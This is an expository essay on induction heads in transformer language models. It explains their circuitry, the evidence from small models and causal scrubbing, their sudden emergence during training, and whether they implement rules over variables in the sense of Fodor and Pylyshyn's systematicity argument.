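# Induction heads in transformers: copying arbitrary tokens and the question of rules over variables

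## What induction heads do and why copying matters to theories of mind

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It continues repeated patterns. If item A came just before item B earlier in a text and A appears again, the induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. The effect is easiest to see with random text. Suppose a researcher draws fifty items at random from a model's vocabulary of 50,000 and gives the model the resulting string twice in a row. On the first pass, the model can do no better on average than to give each vocabulary item a probability of 1 in 50,000. On the second pass it predicts far better, although the string is meaningless and almost certainly never occurred in its training text.

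In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described and named these heads, which they had found in very small transformers. The name alludes to inductive reasoning, in which we expect what has happened before to happen again. The heads also interest philosophers and cognitive scientists because a component that can copy any item, even after an item that never preceded it in training, seems to follow a general rule. According to an influential argument from the 1980s, neural networks have no such rules unless they implement symbol-manipulating computers.

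### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". If each word and the full stop count as one token each, the text has nine tokens, and the model has to predict the tenth.

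The model first replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) called the token's embedding. Both occurrences of "cat" get the same embedding. Each of the nine positions then has its own running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding and changes as each layer of the network adds to it. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself but lets later layers use what earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of numbers per position in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so it can hold several pieces of information at once. After a few layers, the stream at the second "cat" can hold much more than the identity of the token there.

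Most transformers alternate between two kinds of layer. The so-called MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") process each position separately. Attention layers move information from one position to another, and each contains several attention heads that work in parallel. At every position a head multiplies the residual stream $x$ by three matrices of learned numbers, which gives three much shorter vectors, often 64 or 128 numbers long:

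- the query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, at the current position $i$
- the key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, at each position $j$ up to and including the current one
- the value, $v_j = W_V x_j$, at those same positions

The head compares the current query with each key by taking their dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. If the weight on some position is close to one, the head "attends" to that position. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by a fourth learned matrix $W_O$, and adds the result, $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, to the residual stream at the current position.

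Queries and keys determine where a head attends, while the values and $W_O$ determine what it writes when it attends there. Elhage and colleagues call the first part the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit, and they stress that the two are separable. A head could reliably attend to the right place in a text and still write nothing useful.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the second "cat" by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities, so anything that raises the logit of "sat" relative to the others makes "sat" a more probable continuation. Because heads only add to the stream, researchers can calculate how much a particular head contributes directly to a particular token's logit. Much of what they know about induction heads comes from such calculations.

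Training adjusts all these matrices (the model's "weights") over an enormous amount of text, so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. The weights then stay fixed, but the model still predicts better when the text in front of it contains useful information. This improvement without any change to the weights is in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues distinguish two uses of the term. It can mean that a user can put a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and the model will carry on with the next one, or it can mean only that tokens late in a text are easier to predict than tokens near its beginning. The repeated random string is about the simplest case of the second kind, since the only thing to learn from the prompt is the string itself.

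### The definition of an induction head

At the second "cat" in the example, an induction head attends to "sat", the token that came after the first "cat", and raises the logit of "sat". It can find "sat" because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has already written to that position that "cat" came just before. If the model produces "sat", the induction head next attends to "on", and so the model can repeat the whole phrase "sat on the mat".

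The sentence is poor evidence, though, because cats often sit on mats in the text that models learn from, and a model might predict "sat" for that reason alone. Even a transformer with a single attention layer, which cannot form induction heads, does some crude copying. Elhage and colleagues found that such a model amounts to a large collection of statistics about which tokens tend to go together. The simplest cover pairs of neighbouring tokens, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Others let a head raise the probability of a token from earlier in the text if that token could plausibly follow the current one. In ordinary prose, this can be hard to distinguish from real pattern completion.

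Random tokens remove the difficulty, and Olsson and colleagues built them into their definition. An induction head, in their sense, is an attention head that does two things when the model receives a repeated sequence of random tokens:

- Prefix matching: it attends to the token that came just after an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- Copying: its output raises the logit of the token to which it attends.

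A head that met only the first condition would find the right token but leave the prediction unchanged, while one that met only the second would make whatever token it attended to more likely. The test is hard because it is so unlike anything in training. Elhage and colleagues ran an early version on a two-layer model, using a random sequence repeated three times. They thought it was probably the hardest test one could set for these heads, but the heads still attended to the right places.

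Heads fit the definition to varying degrees. Olsson and colleagues report that no head shows the two properties perfectly and that their measurements form a continuum, though a clear group of heads scores far above chance. The definition is also purely behavioural. Researchers can work out the mechanism from the weights in small models without MLP layers, but this is much harder in large models, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by what they do and treat the inner workings as a separate matter. A head in a large model may therefore qualify without anyone having shown that it works the same way as those in the small models.

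Olsson and colleagues summarise the behaviour as a rule for predicting B after the sequence A B … A, "regardless of what A and B are". They contrast it with a memorised table of which tokens follow which. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, most of which will never occur in any text, and the rule covers them all.

In a footnote to the same passage, Olsson and colleagues write more cautiously that induction heads *largely* decouple A from B, and that some heads may specialise in certain kinds of token. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls the copying "largely content-independent". The qualification matters little for most engineering purposes, but it is nearly the whole issue for the philosophical question, because a rule over variables holds for any A and B, while a mechanism that works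 for most tokens may depend on something about those tokens.

### Why copying bears on the dispute about symbols

Connectionism is the view that the mind works as a network of simple units, which learns by changing the strengths of the connections between them. Today's language models descend from the connectionist models of the 1980s. The rival classical view holds that thinking consists of operations on symbols, roughly as in a computer program. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published the best-known attack on connectionism, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. The paper defined the classical view by two claims. The first is that mental representations have parts, as sentences have words, and that the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. The second is that mental processes are sensitive to this structure.

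Their example is the inference from "P and Q" to P. A classical machine needs only one operation for it, which takes any expression of that form and writes out the first part, however long or unfamiliar. In the simple network they compare it with, one node stands for "A and B", another stands for A, and activity in the first excites the second. The node for "A and B" does not contain the node for A. Inferring C from "C and D" requires another pair of nodes and another connection, and the first pair can exist without the second.

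Fodor and Pylyshyn used this contrast to make an argument about what they called systematicity. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A person who had memorised a phrase book might know one sentence without the other, but a native speaker would not. If the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, we would expect this connection. A network might happen to have both abilities, but nothing about being a network explains why it should. They concluded that networks without structured symbols leave systematicity unexplained, while networks that have them merely implement a classical system, as a computer's circuits implement its program. In the second case, the theory of the mind would be a theory of the program. They had no objection to networks as implementations.

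They did not require a classical machine to contain its rules in written form. Its whole program may be wired in, as long as the symbols it operates on really exist in the machine and drive its behavior. Nobody expects to find the sentence "after A B … A, predict B" in a transformer's weights, and its absence does not count against a classical reading of the induction head.

Copying an arbitrary item is about the simplest thing a symbol system does. Inferring P from "P and Q", for example, requires the system to reproduce whatever stands in the first place. The networks of the 1980s, as Fodor and Pylyshyn understood them, had no general way to do this. Those networks learned by association, and the link between two items grew stronger the more often the items occurred together. Association of that kind cannot explain why a model expects B after A when the two never occurred together in training.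 A trained network that can copy any item would therefore be a good test case, and an unusually convenient one, because researchers can trace the steps inside it.

The wider dispute continues. Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern networks now show the abilities that once served as evidence for symbols in the mind, which weakens the old argument. They still find symbolic systems useful for describing the problems that minds have to solve. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, take a position between the two sides. They replaced the internal vectors of several networks with vectors built explicitly from items paired with positions in a structure, and the networks behaved much as before. When they edited these structures inside one language model, it responded as predicted about 90 per cent of the time. They take this to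 mean that networks approximate symbol systems without quite being them.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) are more sceptical in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They re-examined a transformer that other researchers had trained specifically to be systematic, and found that it struggled with rules only slightly different from those in its training. They also argue that good behaviour would not have been enough to meet the challenge. In a language with just four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, a list of all four would produce faultless behaviour but would not explain why a speaker who has three of them must have the fourth. If they are right, even perfect copying on random strings would not settle the main question, and we would have to examine the mechanism to answer it.

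In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner claim, fairly boldly, that the part of the residual stream that records the preceding token works "rather like a variable" in a classical program, because the same operation stores and retrieves the token whichever token it is. A sceptic could reply that copying a single token involves too little structure to interest Fodor and Pylyshyn, or that the operation may work less reliably on tokens that rarely appeared in training. The question is whether an induction head follows a rule over variables, which would apply to every token alike because it mentions none in particular, or only approximates such a rule on tokens familiar from training.

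## How a previous-token head and an induction head combine

Elhage and colleagues worked out how induction heads operate by analyzing very small transformers, with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. In these models, two tables describe most of what a head does, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. A head that followed a rule over variables exactly would have tables of a particular kind, so we can compare those with the tables that training produces.

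### The QK and OV circuits as tables

A head's four matrices always act in pairs. Before the softmax, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is the dot product of a query and a key:

$$q_i^\top k_j = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j$$

Where the head attends depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through their product, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. After attending to position $j$, the head writes $W_O W_V x_j$, so $W_O$ and $W_V$ also matter only through their product, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$.

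In the first layer, $x_j$ is simply the embedding of the token at position $j$ (leaving aside information about position). Writing $W_E$ for the embedding matrix and $W_U$ for the unembedding, we can extend both products until they begin and end at tokens:

- The QK circuit is $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the score that the current token $a$ gives to an earlier token $b$.
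- The OV circuit is $W_U W_{OV} W_E$. The entry in row $c$ and column $b$ is the amount that full attention to $b$ adds to the logit of $c$.

The billions of entries in each table cannot all vary independently, because each product passes through the head's short vectors. We can study the tables separately because, if we record where a head attends and hold that fixed, its output is a linear function of the tokens it attends to.

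Separating the QK and OV circuits causes errors that Elhage and colleagues call bugs, which they often found in their one-layer models. Suppose a head has learned the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", including versions with other words after "keep". The QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit makes "keep" raise the logits of "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit's output for "keep" is the same whichever token attends to it, so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

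### Why one ordinary layer does not suffice

In the text x y z x, where each letter stands for a token, an induction head at the last x should attend to y, because y came after the first x. A first-layer head cannot do this directly, because it computes the key for y from y alone. In the text z y x x, y is also second and the current x is also fourth, so a first-layer head gives y the same score as in x y z x, even though y follows an earlier x only in x y z x.

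A single layer could get around this by collecting a description of the whole text at the last position and decoding it there. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that such a layer would have to be very large. Their proof uses a game in which Alice holds a string of $k$ bits and Bob holds a number between 1 and $k$. Bob has to find the bit at that position, and only Alice may send a message. Because she doesn't know Bob's number, she has to send at least $k$ bits.

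To turn the game into an induction task, we write $k$ pairs followed by a question mark. The second member of each pair is one of Alice's bits. The first member is 0, except in the pair Bob has chosen, where it is a question mark. A model that performs induction at the final question mark will output the bit Bob wants. In a one-layer model, a head's output at that position is a weighted average over the text, and Alice's tokens affect it only through their weighted average and their total weight. Alice could send Bob those few numbers for each head, and Bob could compute the rest. So if the model can do the task, the numbers must take up at least as many bits as Alice needs to send to win the game.

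So the product of the number of heads, the size of their vectors and the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads of fixed size, with precision that grows as the logarithm of the length. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) gives a related limit on chained lookups, in which each token found is the next one to look up. A single attention layer with $k$ heads cannot perform $k+1$ lookups in a row.

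I would not lean on the first theorem to explain why real one-layer models lack induction heads.

Elhage and colleagues' models typically had 12 heads with vectors of 64 numbers and read texts of up to 2,048 tokens. At 16 bits of precision, the product of the number of heads, the vector size and the bits is about 12,000, well above the length of the text. The theorem describes what happens as texts get longer, and it does not rule out success for a model of this size.

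An experiment by Olsson and colleagues gives a more direct explanation. They altered the architecture so that each key became a blend of the keys at two neighbouring positions:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that the model learns, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With these "smeared" keys, a one-layer model showed the same sudden improvement in in-context learning as deeper models. An ordinary one-layer model did not, apparently because its keys lack information about the preceding token.

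### K-composition

In an ordinary transformer, an earlier head has to supply that information. The previous-token head attends from each position to the one before and adds $W_{OV}^{prev} x_{j-1}$ to the residual stream at position $j$. When a head in the next layer computes its key there, it reads the sum. Its score for position $j$ then has two parts:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \;+\; x_i^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{prev}\, x_{j-1}$$

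The second part compares the current token with the token before position $j$. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the later head's keys depend on the earlier head's output. Extending the product to the vocabulary, as before, gives a matching table, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{prev} W_E$. Large entries on its diagonal give a high score to any position whose preceding token is the same as the current one.

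Q-composition is the equivalent for queries, and some models need both. A masked diffusion language model, for example, fills in gaps anywhere in a text, and a gap contains no token to look up. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports that induction heads in such models instead compare the gap's neighbour with the neighbours of tokens elsewhere, so an earlier head has to help build the query as well as the key.

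### The sequence x y z x by hand

Suppose the vocabulary contains only x, y and z. We can represent each token by a one-hot vector, which has a one in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. Suppose also that the residual stream has two separate blocks, one for the current token and one for the previous token. The previous-token block starts empty, and the previous-token head fills it by copying the current-token block from one position back.

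The induction head takes its query from the current-token block and its keys from the previous-token blocks. We set its match score to 5 when the two tokens are the same and to 0 otherwise. At the last position, the current token is x:

| Position | Token | Current-token block | Previous-token block | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | y | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 0.980 |
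| 3 | z | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | x | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.007 |

Only position 2 has x in its previous-token block, so the softmax gives that position a weight of $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or about 0.98, and divides the rest equally among the other three. The head averages the current-token blocks with these weights, which gives about 0.013 for x, 0.980 for y and 0.007 for z. If the OV circuit multiplies these values by ten and nothing else affects the logits, the model gives y a probability above 99.9 per cent.

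If we rename x, y and z as "Paris", "seven" and "blue", the ones move to different places in the one-hot vectors, but the dot product of two one-hot vectors is still 1 if they stand for the same token and 0 otherwise. The scores are therefore still 0, 5, 0 and 0, the attention weights are the same, and the head outputs "seven". More generally, if $P$ is a matrix that reorders a vocabulary of any size, then $(Pa)^\top(Pb) = a^\top b$ for the one-hot vectors $a$ and $b$ of any two tokens. Applying $P$ to the input vectors therefore reorders the output in the same way and changes nothing else.

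The example works because its matching table is 5 times the identity matrix and its OV table is also a multiple of the identity. We can judge other heads by whether their tables stay the same under every possible renaming of the tokens, which happens only if the diagonal entries are all equal and the off-diagonal entries are all equal. A real head with a 64-number bottleneck can only approximate such a table for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

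The ideal circuit treats all tokens alike, but it still has limits. In a text of 1,000 tokens with one match, a score of 5 would put only 13 per cent of the attention on the right position, and the score would have to rise to about 10.8 to restore the 98 per cent. The head also divides its attention equally between repeated matches, such as y and z in x y x z x, which both follow an earlier x. Sanford and colleagues define the induction task as copying the token after the most recent occurrence, so the head would also need to prefer recent positions.

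### Testing for copying with eigenvalues

A table with 2.5 billion entries is too large to inspect by eye, so Elhage and colleagues used its eigenvalues to summarise whether it copies. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ that the matrix only scales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, and the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If $M$ is an OV circuit and $\lambda$ is positive, attending to the mixture of tokens that $v$ represents raises the logits of that same mixture. The mixture might be plural words, or one word with different capitalisations.

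A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. By contrast, 10 of the 12 heads in one of the one-layer models had mostly positive eigenvalues. In the two-layer model, every induction head scored very high on this measure for both its OV circuit and its matching table. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads by the strength of their K-composition, so they considered whether the result was circular. They argued that it was not, because strong composition could just as well have produced negative eigenvalues.

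That reply still holds despite an error they later found in their software. The program had measured something closer to matching than to composition in general, but only its size, not its sign. The corrected figures still showed the link to the previous-token head, and they showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Positive eigenvalues are still weaker evidence than they may look, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Consider an OV table for a vocabulary of two tokens:

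$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix's eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive. But attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the second's by 3, while attending to the second token lowers the first's logit by 2 and raises the second's by 4. The head therefore promotes the second token whichever token it attends to. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. A rule over variables would require every token to raise its own logit.

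A stricter test measures how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. *Induction in Both Directions* applied this test to one representative induction head across its whole vocabulary, and the head passed for only about one source token in five. In the other cases, the head might still raise the right token's logit, and other heads may compensate, but its OV table is far from a multiple of the identity.

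### When training produces the ideal circuit

Training sometimes produces something very like the hand-built example. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on lists of items and labels. Each list was followed by one of its items, and the model had to output that item's label. There were 32 tokens and 32 positions, few enough to examine all the weights.

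Muşat and colleagues rewrote the weights in terms of tokens and positions and found a single line of large entries in each layer. In the first layer, the line connected each position to the one before it. In the second, it connected each token to the same token in the information that the first head had retrieved. In the output layer, it connected each token retrieved by the second head to itself. Apart from some noise, this is the circuit from the x y z x example.

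Muşat and colleagues then explained this structure mathematically, using a simplified transformer that keeps the blocks separate by appending each head's output to the residual stream instead of adding it. If the vectors have $D$ numbers, this model has $28D^2$ weights, but they proved that training on their task uses only 19 independent quantities, however large $D$ is. In practice, only three of these became large. The first makes each label attend to the item before it, the second matches the current item with the retrieved items (like the score of 5 above), and the third outputs the label. When they trained only these three and held the rest at zero, the circuit formed slightly sooner.

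The proof depends on symmetry. The weights start at zero, and the training data have no preferred direction, because rotating all the item vectors together leaves their distribution unchanged. The average update to the weights therefore has no preferred direction either. The only matrices with this property are multiples of the identity, so the relevant blocks of weights take that form throughout training.

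This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a circuit that treats every item alike. It also suggests that we should expect such a circuit when the training data provide no basis for distinguishing between items, as with Muşat and colleagues' data. In ordinary text, some tokens are thousands of times more common than others and appear in very different contexts, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a model trained on such text.

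The separate blocks are another idealisation. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes the residual stream of an ordinary transformer as holding several embeddings in superposition, added together in one vector. The previous-token head adds a transformed copy of the previous token's embedding to this vector, and a later head can pick it out only to the extent that it points in a different direction from everything else in the vector. Muşat and colleagues note that their separate blocks correspond to a very large residual stream, in which the directions barely overlap.

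### How much of a trained head the simple story explains

Causal scrubbing measures how much of a network's behaviour an explanation accounts for. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, researchers replace the network's internal activity with activity from other inputs wherever their explanation implies that the replacement should make no difference. If performance falls, the explanation has left something out.

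The researchers who devised the method tested it on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Two of the heads were induction heads. The researchers examined the model's predictions on ordinary web text, after tokens for which induction is especially useful. The average loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they fed the induction heads an unrelated text. They wanted to explain this difference of 0.053, which is the induction heads' contribution.

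The simple story makes a claim about each of the induction heads' inputs. The queries should depend only on the current token's embedding, the keys only on what the previous-token head has copied from one position back, and the values only on the embedding of the token that the head attends to. The researchers tested each claim separately and then all of them together. They then added details to the story and repeated the tests:

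| Version of the story | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, in ways that do not depend on the particular text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys can also draw on the last three positions | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Some first-layer heads look for copies of the current token, which has the same effect as attending to the current token itself | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
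| The previous-token head also behaves differently around certain tokens | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The percentages are shares of the 0.053 that each version recovers. The simple circuit, which is what most introductions describe, recovers about a third.

Much of the shortfall seems compatible with the idea that the head follows a rule. Several first-layer heads attend mainly to the current token and so change its vector in a predictable way, and the induction heads have learned to read the changed vector. They still use the identity of the current token, but it reaches them by more routes than the simple account allows. The head probably uses three positions because it gives more weight to longer matches, so it responds more strongly to X A B … X A than to A B … A. That rule is more complicated, but it could still apply to any tokens.

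The last row of the table shows a departure from a rule that mentions no particular token. The previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token, and whether it does depends on which tokens are there. In the word "I've", the model splits a curly apostrophe into two tokens, and at "ve" the head partly skips them and attends to "I". When the previous token is "a", the head tends to look two places back. At "to" and at full stops, it often attends to the current token. If we swapped the apostrophe with an ordinary noun throughout a text, the head would attend to different places, which could not happen in the x y z x circuit. The effect is small on average, since allowing for a few such tokens raised the total from 86 to 89 per cent.

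All this concerns one small model. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) found a cleaner split between the layers in another two-layer transformer, trained on an artificial copying task, where the first-layer heads became previous-token heads and the second-layer heads became induction heads. Barez and colleagues write that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger language models, but that the general principle remains. They add that the circuits researchers find for various behaviours typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

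There is some evidence that larger models rely on the same combination of heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested three language models on artificial induction problems before and after disabling eight or nine previous-token heads in each. Pythia 1B ranked the right token first in 4.05 per cent of problems before the heads were disabled and in none afterwards. With the same number of randomly chosen heads disabled instead, it scored 4.4 per cent. The other two results are less convincing. OLMo 1B started at only 1 per cent, so its score could not fall far. OLMoE's score fell from 4.8 to 0.3 per cent without its previous-token heads, but disabling random heads also lowered it to 1.3 per cent. Even Pythia's starting score is very low for a model that has induction heads, which suggests that the test was a poor measure of what those heads can do.

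### Matching by position

A transformer can also perform induction without a previous-token head. Some models add a vector for each position, called a positional embedding, to the residual stream at the start. Heads can then pass positions as well as tokens, much as a program passes memory addresses.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes this second route alongside the first. In the sequence x y z x, a "duplicate-token" head in the first layer attends from the last x to the first and copies the first x's positional embedding, which represents position 1. The induction head uses this embedding to form a query that matches the next position, so it attends to position 2 and copies y. This is Q-composition, since the earlier head's output goes into the query. The step from 1 to 2 is easy for a head to learn if the positional embeddings consist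 of sine and cosine waves, because shifting by one position then rotates the vector.

Olsson and colleagues report this mechanism in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Elhage and colleagues' models could not use it because they used positions to compute queries and keys but did not add them to the residual stream. Models with rotary attention, a popular method that encodes position by rotating queries and keys, cannot use it either.

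An ideal circuit of this second kind also passes the renaming test, because the duplicate-token head only needs to recognise that two tokens are the same, and the induction head then works with positions until it copies the token it finds. On a repeated random string, the two circuits could produce identical predictions and induction-head attention patterns, so the behavioural definition does not distinguish them. Only the first circuit stores a record in the residual stream at y that x came before, and Millière and Buckner compare this record to a variable. In the second circuit, x and y are linked only because their positions are next to each other.

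## Why induction heads appear suddenly in training

Training changes a model's weights only slightly at each step, so most measures of performance improve gradually. But a model can train on billions of tokens without forming any induction heads, and then form several within a small fraction of its training.

### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues reported this in 2022, after comparing snapshots of 34 transformers from different points in training. To measure in-context learning, they subtracted a model's loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats.

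Early in training, the models' loss was less than 0.15 nats lower on the 500th token than on the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference rose to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The final difference was about the same for small and large models, which is surprising because larger models do better at most things.

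Induction heads formed in the same window. Loss normally falls more and more slowly, but here it briefly fell faster, producing a bump in the loss curve. The curve averages over so many tokens that a visible bump suggests a widespread change in the model's predictions. One-layer models showed no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues ruled out the training schedule and the particular dataset as explanations for the sudden appearance of induction heads. No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with it, and small models trained on a different dataset went through the same transition. They called the transition a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

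To see what a model gains, they compared its predictions for the opening of the first Harry Potter book at the start and end of the window. The name "Dursleys" occurs several times in the passage, and the model splits "The Dursleys" into four tokens, ending in "leys". After the phase change, the model predicted "leys" much better. But it became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first occurrence of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and the model now predicted the "D" of "Dursley".

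The model's mistake on "Mrs Potter" is as informative as its success, because a model that has begun to predict B after A B … A will make exactly this error. If the model had only learned more about English, it would have had little reason to get worse at this phrase.

The coincidence in time is still weak evidence that induction heads caused the gain. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 snapshots of each large model, so two changes could fall in the same interval without being closely linked. They also suggest that the heads and the gain may share a cause, because the model may learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at once.

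### What happens when keys include the previous token

The smeared-key experiment tests the link more directly because it changes how easily induction heads can form. When each key includes some of the previous position's key, a single head can do the matching that otherwise requires a previous-token head and K-composition.

If the lack of induction heads was holding back in-context learning, one-layer models should now go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it sooner. Both happened. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might have come early and the rest at the original time. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the large gain. Bigger models may have other mechanisms as well.

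The one-layer models with smeared keys also improved suddenly, although they did not need a previous-token head. So the time it takes to form such a head cannot be the only cause of the abruptness.

### Why the parts form together

The usual explanation for the sudden appearance of induction heads is that each part of the circuit is nearly useless without the others. Matching the current token against previous-token information doesn't help unless an earlier head has supplied that information, and supplying it has little benefit unless a later head reads it.

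Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate this with a toy problem in which a model must learn three vectors, but only their product affects the loss. Single numbers are enough to show the effect. If the product should be 1, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

and training pushes $a$ upward at the rate $bc(1-abc)$. When all three numbers are 0.1, the push is about 0.01. When $b$ and $c$ have already reached 1, the push on the same $a$ is 0.9, or 90 times as strong. If all three start small, they barely move for a long time. As each grows it speeds up the other two, and the loss drops suddenly. If $b$ and $c$ are at 1 from the start, $a$ approaches 1 along a smooth curve with no plateau.

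They then looked for such parts in a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. Each input consisted of two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model had to find the right one earlier in the input. For a while it was right half the time, because it had learned only to choose between the two labels in the input. Then its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

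Singh and colleagues repeated the training with some parts of the circuit fixed at their ideal behaviour from the first step, a method they call clamping. Whatever remained still had to be learned:

| Ideal from the start | Still to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | A plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous position | Everything else | Much the same |
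| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | The previous-token head and matching | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token head and copying | Matching | A nearly smooth decline |
| The previous-token head and matching | Copying | A smooth decline |

The plateau largely disappears when only one part remains to be learned, as in the toy problem. Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. They did not expect copying to matter, because most earlier work had treated it as the easy part.

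Different features of the data also affect how long each part takes to learn. Matching took longer when there were more kinds of character, and copying took much longer when there were more labels, but neither change slowed the other part. Singh and colleagues suggest that a language model with a larger vocabulary may form induction heads later for this reason.

The trained network could handle characters from 100 classes it had never seen. It could also handle pairs of labels that had never appeared together, but it had seen every individual label in training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that matching extends to new items. It shows only that copying extends to new combinations of familiar labels, which is less than a rule over variables would require.

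### How long the plateau lasts

Muşat and colleagues derived the length of the wait mathematically. They returned to their simplified transformer and allowed only its three important quantities to change. With $N$ pairs of items and labels in each list, the quantities always emerge in the same order, which is roughly the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them:

1. The model first learns to output what the second layer retrieves. Before training, attention spreads evenly and returns an average of the whole list. The right label makes up a small share of that average, so passing it on helps a little. This stage takes a time proportional to $N$.
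2. The model then learns to match the current item. Even an untrained first layer gives each label a faint trace of the item before it, but the trace weakens as the list gets longer. The push towards matching is proportional to $1/N^2$, so this stage takes a time proportional to $N^2$.
3. Finally, each label learns to attend to the item just before it. The other two quantities now make this very useful, so it follows quickly.

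The total time grows with $N^2$, so it roughly quadruples when a long list doubles in length. The proof needs strong assumptions: all the vectors are at right angles to one another, all three quantities start at exactly zero, and the right answer is always the last label in the list (though the model cannot exploit this). The three quantities correspond to those in an earlier model by Gautam Reddy, who set the attention scores directly and did not show how ordinary training would produce them.

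More realistic transformers behave similarly. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained two-layer transformers with MLP layers on the same kind of lookup task and measured how long they took to reach 5 per cent accuracy:

$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 0.55\, N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\, N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

Doubling the number of pairs made the plateau almost five times as long, slightly more than Muşat and colleagues' formula predicts. Doubling the vocabulary made it about 1.7 times as long.

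Zucchet and colleagues argue that a plateau can arise even within a single attention layer. If only one of $T$ tokens matters, it gets $1/T$ of the attention at the start, so the layer learns very slowly how to use it. Until the layer has learned some of this, it gains nothing by attending to the right token. Once the layer starts to get better at both attending to the token and using it, each improvement speeds up the other. This could explain why the one-layer models with smeared keys still changed abruptly.

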